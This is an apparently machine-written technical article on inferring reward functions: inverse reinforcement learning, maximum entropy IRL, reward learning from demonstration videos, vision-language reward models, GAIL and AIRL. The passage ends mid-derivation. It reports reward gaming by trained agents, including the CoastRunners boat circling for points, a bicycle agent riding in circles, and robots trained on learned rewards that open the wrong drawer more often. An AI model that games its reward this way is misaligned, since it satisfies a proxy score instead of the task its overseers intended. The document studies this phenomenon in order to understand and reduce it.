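# Inferring reward functions from data: inverse reinforcement learning, learning from demonstrations and inverse reward design

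## Rewards, demonstrations and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent pursuing it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, a rule that scores what an agent does, and an algorithm finds the highest-scoring behaviour by trial and error. IRL starts with the behaviour, usually recordings of a person doing the task, and works back to a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes uses ranging from teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flights to predicting taxi drivers' routes.

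### Markov decision processes

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory τ, a sequence of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

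G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ below 1, a reward counts for less the later it comes. The value function V(s) of a policy is the average return from state s onward under that policy. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state.

Take a robot on a floor of six squares, three wide and two high. It starts at the bottom left and can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Entering the top right square earns 10 points and ends the episode. Every other move earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. The shortest route takes three moves, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A robot that wanders and needs five moves gets 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. Under an optimal policy the squares have these values:

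| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 9 | 10 | goal |
| Bottom row | 8.1 (start) | 9 | 10 |

The dynamics in this example are deterministic, meaning that each action has one possible result. On a slippery floor, where a move sometimes sends the robot in a random direction, the values would be averages over the possible results. The reward depends only on the square the robot enters. Other reward functions depend on the state and the action, or on the state, the action and the next state. The choice matters a good deal when a learned reward is used in a new environment.

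### The trouble with writing a reward by hand

On six squares the reward takes one line to write, but for most tasks the designer can write only a proxy reward, a stand-in that may differ from the true reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known example. Most people take the aim of the boat-racing game CoastRunners to be finishing quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route and earn nothing directly for progress around the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the score. The agent found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

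The learning algorithm had worked correctly in that it maximised the proxy reward, but the true reward was for finishing the race. Clark and Amodei suggested learning from demonstrations as one remedy, since the vast majority of human players head for the finish.

Writing the reward function more carefully would have fixed the boat's behavior, but care helps less when a task involves many considerations at once. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where it is difficult to specify exactly how to trade the considerations off against one another. A competent driver makes these trade-offs on every trip without assigning numbers to them.

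### Inferring a reward and copying actions

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the formulation of the problem that later work adopted. The learner has an MDP without its reward function and optimal behaviour in that MDP, given as either a complete policy or a finite set of trajectories. It must find a reward function for which that behaviour is optimal. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then use this reward function to learn a policy.

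Behavioural cloning learns a policy directly from demonstrations, without inferring a reward. It uses the demonstrations as labelled examples to train a classifier that predicts the expert's action from the state. It does not require a model of the dynamics or assume that the expert is optimal.

The traditional weakness of behavior cloning is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the clone to a state that the expert never visited, and because the training data don't cover that state, the clone makes further mistakes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates the standard bound, which is that the loss in return is at most on the order of the error rate per step, times the number of steps, times the largest possible return. With up to 1 point per step, 100 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, that is 0.01 × 100 × 100 = 100 points, the full return available.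 Since the largest possible return grows with the length of the task, the bound grows with the square of the length.

The same paper shows that this penalty is often avoidable. If the classifier minimizes the logarithmic loss, the expert is deterministic and the same policy applies at every time step, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Foster and colleagues also trained clones on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total reward rescaled to the same range for every length, and the gap to the expert did not widen on longer tasks. Their main analysis assumes that the classifier can represent the expert's policy exactly, which nobody can guarantee for a human expert. Still, compounding error is a weaker argument for inferring rewards than it was in 2000.

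The argument from transfer has held up better. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose the demonstrator on the six squares always goes up and then right twice. A clone learns to go up from the start and right along the top row. If a wall is then added between the top left and top middle squares, the clone goes up and pushes against it forever, while an agent that has the reward of 10 at the goal can plan again and go along the bottom. Arora and Doshi observe that far smaller changes, such as a different level of noise in the dynamics, can make a copied policy unusable. This all assumes that the learner has recovered the right reward.

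### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Demonstrations alone do not determine a unique reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same return and is therefore optimal, so a zero reward fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They used linear inequalities to describe all the rewards that fit a given policy, including zero, and added rules of thumb for choosing among them. According to The Gradient, their method favours rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best one, and it penalises large rewards so that most states get none. These rules are reasonable, but the algorithm's designer chose them rather than inferring them from the data.

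Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies as it was, so an optimal agent behaves the same either way. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, and define a new reward

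R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

R′ and R have the same optimal policies, whatever the dynamics, because most of the extra terms cancel when summed along a trajectory. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way, and if Φ is zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives the corresponding result for single decisions: shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

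Shaping can make a reward look very different. On the six squares, let Φ be the values in the table above, with zero at the goal. Moving right from the start now earns 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. The last move into the goal earns 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0. Stepping back from the bottom middle to the start earns 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. The shaped reward gives nothing for reaching the goal and penalizes every step away from it, but watching an optimal robot for any length of time would not distinguish it from the original.

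Designers add shaping rewards because intermediate rewards speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the potential form is also necessary to guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, unless one knows more about the MDP. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in the boat race as a shaping reward that can change the optimal policy. With a potential-based reward and no discounting, the boat would have received a net bonus of zero for a full circle, because it would have ended at the potential it started from. Klassen quotes an older case from Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 work on a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but forgot to punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

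Other ambiguities are harmful. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two rewards can agree in every state the demonstrator visited but differ in states that no demonstration reached, and the difference shows only when an agent gets there. Shaping is also no longer harmless when a learner stores the shaped reward without its dependence on the next state, because the reward then includes the dynamics of the original environment.

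### The maximum entropy model

People don't always act optimally, and recordings of their behaviour include detours and mistakes. If IRL assumes strictly optimal behaviour, a single mistake can rule out every reward function except trivial ones, such as one that is zero everywhere. IRL therefore needs a behavioural model (an assumption about how a person's reward function leads to their behaviour) that allows for mistakes. The most widely used model comes from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008).

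They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, that is, the most random one, on the grounds that it expresses no preference beyond what the features imply. When the dynamics are deterministic, that distribution has a simple form:

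p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ. The normalising constant Z is the sum of exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra point of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as likely.

Fitting the model means choosing the reward parameters θ that make the demonstrations most probable. The log-probability of one demonstration is R(τ) − log Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to θ works out as the average of the reward's derivative over the model's own trajectories, so the gradient of the whole fit is

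(average of ∇R over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇R over trajectories drawn from the model).

Each step of the fit raises the reward for what the expert does and lowers it for what the current model predicts. The fit is finished when the demonstrated and predicted behavior match on average.

The six squares serve as an example again, now without discounting. Suppose the bottom middle and bottom right squares are wet, and the demonstrator has exactly three moves to reach the goal. There are three ways to do it. Going up at once crosses no wet squares, going up in the middle column crosses one, and going up in the last column crosses two. Let the reward be θ for each wet square. (The 10 points for the goal belong to all three routes and cancel out.) In ten demonstrations the person takes the dry route seven times, the route with one wet square twice and the route with two once, for an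 average of 0.4 wet squares. The fit begins at θ = 0:

| θ | exp(R) for 0, 1 and 2 wet squares | Z | Probabilities | Model's average | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 | 0.4 − 1.00 = −0.60 |
| −0.60 | 1, 0.55, 0.30 | 1.85 | 54%, 30%, 16% | 0.62 | 0.4 − 0.62 = −0.22 |
| −1.06 | 1, 0.35, 0.12 | 1.47 | 68%, 24%, 8% | 0.40 | 0 |

One step of size 1 along the gradient from the first row gives the second, and repeated steps converge to the third. The inferred penalty for a wet square is about 1.06 points. The model's probabilities are close to, but not equal to, the observed 70, 20 and 10 percent, because the fit matches only the average number of wet squares. If the true reward is any multiple of the number of wet squares, matching that average guarantees that the model's average reward equals the demonstrator's. This guarantee goes back to Abbeel and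 Ng.

The example also shows how noise affects the ambiguities of the previous section. Doubling θ to −2.12 keeps the dry route the best but raises its probability from 68 to 88 percent. The scale of the reward, which can't be inferred from optimal behaviour, can therefore be inferred from how often the demonstrator errs, provided that the model of the errors is right. Potential shaping still can't be detected, because it adds the same constant to all three routes, which share a start and an end, and the constant cancels in the division by Z. More generally, Gleave and Toyer prove that shaping preserves the policy of this kind of noisy agent under all dynamics.

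The maximum entropy model compares whole trajectories. This gives different results from assigning probabilities to actions one decision at a time, as some earlier IRL methods did. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths, two of which share their first move. The six squares have the same layout. If the floor were dry, the maximum entropy model would give each route a probability of one third. The decision-by-decision model would split evenly at the start, giving 50 percent to the route that goes up at once and 25 percent to each of the others, solely because of where the forks lie.

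Real tasks have too many trajectories to list when computing Z, so Ziebart and colleagues used a recursion that works backwards from the end states. They tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, on a road network with more than 300,000 states. On 7,403 trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4 percent, and the best variant of the decision-by-decision model gave 77.7 percent. The improvement over the decision-by-decision model is small but statistically significant. The test measures how well the model predicts drivers' routes, and a reward function can predict routes well in Pittsburgh without matching what the drivers care about.

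The formula goes wrong when the dynamics are random, because a high enough reward can outweigh a low chance of success, as though the demonstrator could control random outcomes. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) presents a causal entropy version that counts only the randomness in the agent's actions, given what the agent knows when it takes each one, and leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged.

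Two other families of methods handle the ambiguity differently. Margin-based IRL, as in *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006), looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. It works poorly when the demonstrations are so imperfect that no such reward exists. Bayesian IRL, proposed in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), assigns a probability to every candidate reward instead of choosing one, but it needs so much computation that it has largely been limited to small problems.

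### Kinds of data

All the methods so far need full demonstrations, with the state and action recorded at every step. Adversarial IRL, which fits the maximum entropy model with neural networks, needs them too. Often the available data contain less. A video of a person pouring a drink shows how the scene changes but doesn't record the motor commands a robot would need. A success example contains even less, only a single state or image in which the task is done. According to course slides from Stanford University, one can use success examples to learn a classifier that recognises the goal, and demonstrations to learn a full reward.

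A reward that someone has written down is also data. OpenAI included CoastRunners in its set of racing games on the assumption that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent learned to circle a lagoon and hit targets for points without finishing the race. The choice of that score was still evidence of what its designers wanted, and inverse reward design treats a proxy reward as this kind of evidence.

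## Rewards learned from a few videos: Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016)

A sensor can detect whether a door is open, but there is no convenient sensor for whether someone has poured a drink. Sermanet, Xu and Levine (2016), in *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning*, proposed computing the reward from camera images and learning what to look for from about a dozen videos of the task. The method needs no record of the demonstrator's actions, so a person can demonstrate the task with their own hand. The robot then finds its own movements by reinforcement learning.

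A common alternative at the time was to give the robot an image of the finished task and reward it for making its camera image similar to that one. Sermanet and colleagues objected that a target image doesn't show which parts of the picture matter. A robot might get as much reward for matching the shadows on a door as for opening it.

### Features from an image classifier

The method starts with Inception, a neural network trained to recognise objects using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had labelled by content. Inception turns an image into successive layers of numbers, called activations. The lower layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and the higher ones to more abstract features such as kinds of object.

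Sermanet and colleagues passed each video frame through Inception and kept all the activations from the middle layers upwards. The first of these layers alone has 35 × 35 × 256 = 313,600 activations. Together, the activations serve as the state, and the reward is a function of that state. Inception had been trained to name objects, and they did not retrain it, relying on its features being general enough to tell an open door from a closed one.

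With hundreds of thousands of features and only a dozen videos, a flexible model would overfit by learning accidental details of those videos. Most of the method's simplifications are there to prevent this.

### Independent Gaussians

Fitting the maximum entropy model requires Z, the sum over all the trajectories that the dynamics allow. Nobody can write down the dynamics of Inception's activations, and estimating Z by sampling would take a large number of robot trials. Sermanet and colleagues assumed instead that every sequence of activations is possible, and that each activation at each time step is independent of all the others. The probability then becomes a product:

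p(τ) = ∏ₜ ∏ᵢ exp(Rᵢ(sᵢₜ)) / Zᵢₜ

Here sᵢₜ is the activation of feature i at time t. If each Rᵢ is a suitable quadratic function, each factor is a Gaussian (a bell curve), and Z has a known formula. Fitting the model then requires only the mean and variance of each feature in the demonstrations. Each feature's reward is the logarithm of its bell curve, so it is highest at the feature's average value in the demonstrations and falls with the square of the distance from it. Sermanet and colleagues compare the model to naive Bayes, a simple classifier that also treats its inputs as independent, and call this independence approximation "quite drastic".

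The independent model does not compare what the demonstrator did with what else they could have done. In the six-square example from the previous section, every route includes the starting square, so a bonus for that square cancels out in Z and has no effect on the fit. The independent model has no such cancellation, so it would reward the robot for standing at the start because the demonstrator is often there. Likewise, a table visible throughout a video would count as something the demonstrator wanted.

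The model also can't represent combinations of features, such as a hand on the handle while the door is ajar. And it counts much of the same evidence many times, because neighbouring activations in an image network tend to rise and fall together.

### Dividing a video into steps

One Gaussian per feature averages over the whole task, which is too coarse for a task like pouring, where the scene changes from an empty glass to a full one. The method therefore cuts each video into steps and learns a separate reward for each. It chooses the cuts that minimise the average standard deviation of the features within steps, so that the frames in each step are as similar as possible.

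Suppose a single feature has the values 1, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 9 in six frames. A cut after the third frame gives two segments that each have a standard deviation of 0.47, so the average is also 0.47. A cut after the second frame gives standard deviations of 0 and 2.92, which average 1.46, and the other cuts average at least 1.46. The method would cut after the third frame, where the scene changes.

The full search tries every combination of cuts, which is slow when there are many steps. Sermanet and colleagues describe a faster version that cuts the video in two and then cuts each part again. The method divides each video separately and then pools the matching steps, assuming that all the demonstrations go through the same steps in the same order.

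"Unsupervised" in the paper's title means that nobody labelled the videos to show where each step begins or which frames show success. The method still depends on a good deal of human input, since people labelled the ImageNet photographs, selected videos of a single task and set the number of steps.

### A reward for each step

The 2016 version of the paper scores a frame by comparing it with the average frame of a step, using only the 32 features that best distinguish that step. It ranks the features by

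z = 5 |μ⁺ − μ⁻| − (σ⁺ + σ⁻)

where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are a feature's mean and standard deviation in frames that belong to the step, and μ⁻ and σ⁻ are the same quantities in the other frames. A feature that responds to the table has about the same mean in both groups, so it ranks low and drops out. This repairs some of the damage done by the independence assumption.

The paper then gives the reward for step g as

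R_g(s) = (1/n) Σⱼ (sⱼ − μⱼ⁺)² / σⱼ⁺

and describes it as the log-probability of independent Gaussians. As printed, this can't be right. The logarithm of a Gaussian is −(s − μ)² / (2σ²) plus a constant, which is highest at the mean, whereas the printed formula has no minus sign and is lowest there. Take a feature with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A frame with the value 2 matches the step perfectly and gets a reward of 0, while a frame with the value 4 gets 4 / 0.5 = 8. The formula also divides by σ where a Gaussian has σ². The rewards plotted in the paper rise as the task nears completion, so the missing sign is probably a misprint and not an error in the experiments.

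For the version published in 2017, Sermanet and colleagues also trained a linear classifier for each step. A linear classifier bases its decision on a weighted sum of the activations. To their surprise, these classifiers didn't overfit, and they did slightly better than the 32 selected features.

### Combining the steps

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a single reward, so the method adds up the step rewards and doubles the weight with each step:

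R = Σ Rᵢ · 2^(i−1), for i = 2 to n

The sum leaves out the first step because it is the starting situation. With three steps, the formula gives R = 2R₂ + 4R₃. In the pouring task, R₂ detects pouring and R₃ detects a full glass. Some invented values show how the weights work:

| Frame | R₂ | R₃ | R = 2R₂ + 4R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle next to an empty glass | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Liquid flowing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
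| Glass full | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.0 |

Without the weights, the last two frames would get 1.0 and 1.1, and the robot would gain little by finishing. Because the weights double at each step, a full score on the last step also always outweighs full scores on all the earlier steps combined.

If each step reward lies between 0 and 1, R can be as high as 6. But one of the paper's plots shows a combined reward for three steps that ranges only from 0 to 2, which would fit weights of 1 and 2 with one step active at a time. This difference is harmless because it is only in scale.

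The combined reward depends only on the current frame, not on whether the earlier steps took place. In a test video that began with a full glass, the reward was high from the start.

### Results on video

Sermanet and colleagues used a smartphone to film two tasks, opening a door and pouring a liquid. To test the method, they compared the steps it detected with the true steps, which people had marked in each video. They measured the overlap between a detected step and a marked one as the time the two share divided by the time covered by at least one of them.

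| Average overlap | Door, 2 steps | Door, 3 steps | Pouring, 2 steps | Pouring, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps found in training videos | 76.1% | 66.9% | 91.6% | 58.8% |
| Random steps in the right order | 52.5% | 55.4% | 65.9% | 52.9% |
| Learned reward on test videos, linear classifier | 75.0% | 53.6% | 69.2% | 49.6% |
| Learned reward on test videos, 32 features | 72.4% | 52.9% | 65.4% | 40.0% |
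| Random output on test videos | 33.6% | 25.5% | 31.1% | 25.1% |

The method works well with two steps. With three, the steps it finds in the pouring videos are only about 6 points better than random ones. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that each task has one strong visual change and that the others are more subtle. The learned rewards score roughly twice as high as random output in every column, but an overlap of 50 percent means that a step's reward is often active at the wrong time or inactive during the step.

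Selecting between 32 and 64 features worked well, but accuracy fell to zero with more than 8,192. The independence assumption is a plausible cause, since each added feature brings more repeated evidence.

The plots show several failures. In one pouring video, the reward stayed flat while the glass filled, probably because the transparent liquid looked like the glass. In another, the reward was already high when the glass was empty. The reward for having a hand on the door handle was noisy or wrong in three of the test videos, although the rewards for an open and a closed door were fairly reliable.

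### Opening a door with a robot

Sermanet and colleagues also tested whether the reward was good enough to learn from, which the overlap figures don't show. They used it to train a real robot arm, with a camera above its shoulder, to open a door. They learned the reward from 11 videos, some of which showed other doors or a human hand. In each iteration, the robot made 10 attempts with varied motor commands. The PI² algorithm then averaged the commands, giving exponentially more weight to attempts with more reward. For comparison, they also ran the same algorithm with a reward from a motion sensor in the door handle.

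After 11 iterations, or 110 attempts, the robot opened the door reliably. It learned about as fast with the video reward as with the sensor, and sometimes faster. This held even when the reward was learned only from videos of people, and that reward still reached its maximum when the robot opened the door.

Someone first guided the robot's arm through the door-opening movement by hand. According to *Teaching Robots to Understand Semantic Concepts* (Levine and Sermanet, 2017), this starting demonstration succeeded about 10 percent of the time, and learning raised that to 100 percent. Because about one attempt in ten already succeeded, the reward mainly had to pick out the good attempts. The experiment gives little evidence about whether the reward could guide a robot that had never opened a door, or whether a longer search would have found ways to get a high reward with the door closed.

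The camera also stayed in the same place for the demonstrations and the robot's attempts, and Sermanet and colleagues left changes of viewpoint to future work. In *Time-Contrastive Networks*, Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem by learning new features from unlabelled videos filmed from several viewpoints at once.

### Vision-language models as reward models

The 2016 method needs new videos for every task. Its successors are vision-language models, which take a video of the robot and a sentence describing the task and return a score, so one model can be used for many tasks.

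Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, including Levine, trained two such models in *RoboReward* (2026), with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both start from Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, and score a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

The main difficulty was the training data, because collections of robot videos contain mostly successes. Lee and colleagues turned some of these successes into failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the task was finished. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on their benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. The larger model had an error of 0.67, slightly better than the 0.69 of GPT-5 mini, the best general-purpose model they tested.

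They then used the larger model as the reward for a real robot arm and compared it with a person who judged every attempt:

| Reward used in training | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

The success rates come from 20 trials each, so the 10-point gap on the drawer could be chance.

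Robometer is a second model built on Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion parameters. At every frame, it estimates the robot's progress and the chance that the task is done. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the task done better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For a successful demonstration of T frames, they labelled the progress at frame t as t/T. This is a simple behavioural model in which the demonstrator gets closer to the goal at a steady pace.

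No such label exists for a failed attempt, so they used failures only in comparisons, where the model has to rank a success above a failure. They also included videos played partly backwards, with falling progress labels, to teach the model that progress can be undone. On videos from new scenes, they used Kendall's τ to measure how well the model's final scores ranked failed, partial and successful attempts. A perfect ranking has a τ of 1, and a random one has a τ of around 0. The model scored 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 with comparisons added and 0.64 with failed attempts added as well. RoboReward's smaller model scored 0.50.

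With Robometer as the reward, a robot's success rate on one task rose from 20 to 85 percent within 45 minutes of training. With RoboReward it reached 55 percent, partly because RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object.

### Known errors of the newer models

With labels such as t/T, a model can easily learn to track elapsed time instead of the state of the task. A common test of reward models has the same weakness, because it measures how closely a model's score follows elapsed time in successful videos. A model that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect score of 1. Robometer gets 0.94 on the version of this test in its paper.

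Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, built a harder test from 1,117 real robot videos that include dropped objects, wrong placements and undone work, and ran 27 reward models on it. Robometer detected only 26 percent of the moments at which progress was lost, and most of the losses it reported hadn't happened. RoboReward's smaller model detected 4 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model with no training for this task, had the best overall result for detecting losses. When given the whole video, it detected 24 percent of them, and about three quarters of the losses it reported were real.

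Misplaced objects were especially hard to detect, because the movement looks like progress unless the model compares it with the instruction. No model could report that the camera's view was blocked.

The final scores were much more useful than the frame-by-frame ones. When Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol ranked the attempts, the top tenth contained about twice as many complete successes as a random tenth. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked final results better than Robometer, with a τ of 0.70 against 0.47. These models are already good enough to select training videos, even though their frame-by-frame estimates of progress are poor.

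Reward models can also miss careless execution. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three other reward models with human judges. The models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better in 72 to 77 percent of cases for picking up and placing objects, but in only 52 to 62 percent for using tools. Guessing would give 50 percent. In one video, two of the models kept raising the reward as a robot pouring nuts from a cup spilled some beside the plate. Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of recorded failures. As a remedy that needs no extra training, *D&A* (2026) has the model write out what success would look like before it scores the video.

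Errors of this kind matter more once a robot trains on the reward. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and counted how often it opened the upper one instead. Before training, it succeeded in 17 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14 percent. Training changed these rates by the following number of percentage points:

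| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on Robometer would have seemed to be going well to someone who watched only the success rate. The effect also appeared on a real robot, where Robometer training raised the share of trials in which the robot opened the wrong drawer from 8 to 24 percent.

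Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula much like the maximum entropy model. If training maximises reward while keeping the policy close to where it started, the new probability of each outcome is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the outcome's reward and β sets how strongly the policy is kept close to its starting point. When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer openings 0.61. The average for all attempts was only 0.32, because most failures achieve very little, so both outcomes became more common.

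The 2016 door experiment was very unlikely to reveal such a problem, because it used one door and 110 attempts, whereas each of these training runs took 5,040 attempts.

The explanation also suggests a test to run before training, in which researchers label a few hundred attempts by the untrained robot, score them and check whether any kind of failure scores above average. In all nine cases that Luo and colleagues examined, the test correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase. To reduce the problem, after each attempt they put every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. Success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.9. This method requires a simulator, because objects can't be moved back in a recorded video of a real robot.

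## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: separating the goal from the environment

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses neural networks to fit the maximum entropy model when the environment's dynamics are unknown. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They also wanted to solve a second problem, which is that a learned reward often depends on the environment of the demonstrations and can mislead an agent in a different one. AIRL tries to separate the part of the reward that expresses the goal from the part that comes from the training environment.

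A maximum entropy fit compares what the expert does with what the current model predicts. Sermanet and colleagues dropped this comparison when they treated all features as independent. AIRL restores it by training a policy on the current reward and using a classifier, the discriminator, to compare the policy's behavior with the demonstrations.

### Imitation with a discriminator

The idea of training against a discriminator comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces data such as images, and a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an item is real rather than generated. The discriminator learns to make this estimate more accurately while the generator learns to produce items that the discriminator rates as likely to be real.

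*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied this to behaviour. In its method, GAIL, the policy is the generator, and the discriminator sees state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon considered IRL indirect for anyone who only wants to imitate, because the learner must still run reinforcement learning on the reward to find out how to act. They proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to looking for a policy with nearly the same occupancy measure as the expert. The occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

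Matching the demonstrations exactly would be a bad target when there are only a few, because most pairs of states and actions in a large environment never appear in the data and the learner would have to avoid all of them. GAIL instead minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a smoother measure of how far apart two distributions are, which a discriminator can estimate. It alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in one update.

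Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60 percent of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, Reacher. GAIL generally needed few demonstrations, but it took about as many steps in the simulator as training the expert from the true reward had taken.

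GAIL produces a good policy but no usable reward. If p_E is the frequency of a state–action pair in the expert's data and p_π its frequency in the learner's, the best possible discriminator is

D = p_E / (p_E + p_π).

Here D is the probability that the pair came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, which doesn't affect the argument.) A pair that makes up 3 percent of the expert's data and 1 percent of the learner's gets D = 0.75. Once the learner imitates the expert perfectly, every pair gets 0.5. Fu and colleagues point out that such a discriminator is useless as a reward, because a new agent trained on it would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

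Taking the discriminator from an earlier stage of training doesn't solve this. Its output then depends on the mistakes the learner was making at the time, and on how often each policy reaches each state, and therefore on the dynamics. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this dependence on the dynamics as the reason policies trained on GAIL's log D fail in new environments.

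### Filling in the policy's probabilities

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, found a way for the discriminator to retain a reward. In an ordinary GAN, nobody can compute the probability that the generator would produce a given image. A policy is different, because it assigns a known probability to every action. The discriminator therefore doesn't have to learn the learner's side of the comparison. For a trajectory τ, Finn and colleagues set

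D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), with p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z.

Here q(τ) is the policy's probability of the trajectory, and p(τ) is the maximum entropy model of the expert. The program fills in the value of q(τ), so only R and Z have to be learned. The discriminator is optimal when p(τ) equals the expert's true distribution, whatever the policy, so the target for R no longer changes as the policy improves.

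Finn and colleagues proved that training this discriminator is a form of maximum entropy IRL. The best Z estimates the normalising constant, and the gradient for R is the same as in the maximum entropy fit. The policy maximises reward plus entropy, which pushes it towards the distribution the model predicts. GAIL's discriminator lacks this structure, so the reward stays implicit in the discriminator, which the user discards after training.

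The paper contained no experiments. Fu and colleagues implemented the method and called it GAN-GCL, after guided cost learning, the earlier IRL algorithm it is equivalent to. It performed badly on all but the simplest task. They found that a discriminator trained on whole trajectories overfits easily, which makes sense when 50 demonstrations provide only 50 examples of expert behaviour. Trajectory probabilities are also hard to work with because they include the product of the action probabilities. If a policy makes every action 1 percent less likely over 500 steps, the trajectory becomes about 150 times less likely (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066).

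### The discriminator for single steps

AIRL applies the same structure to one state and one action at a time:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s))

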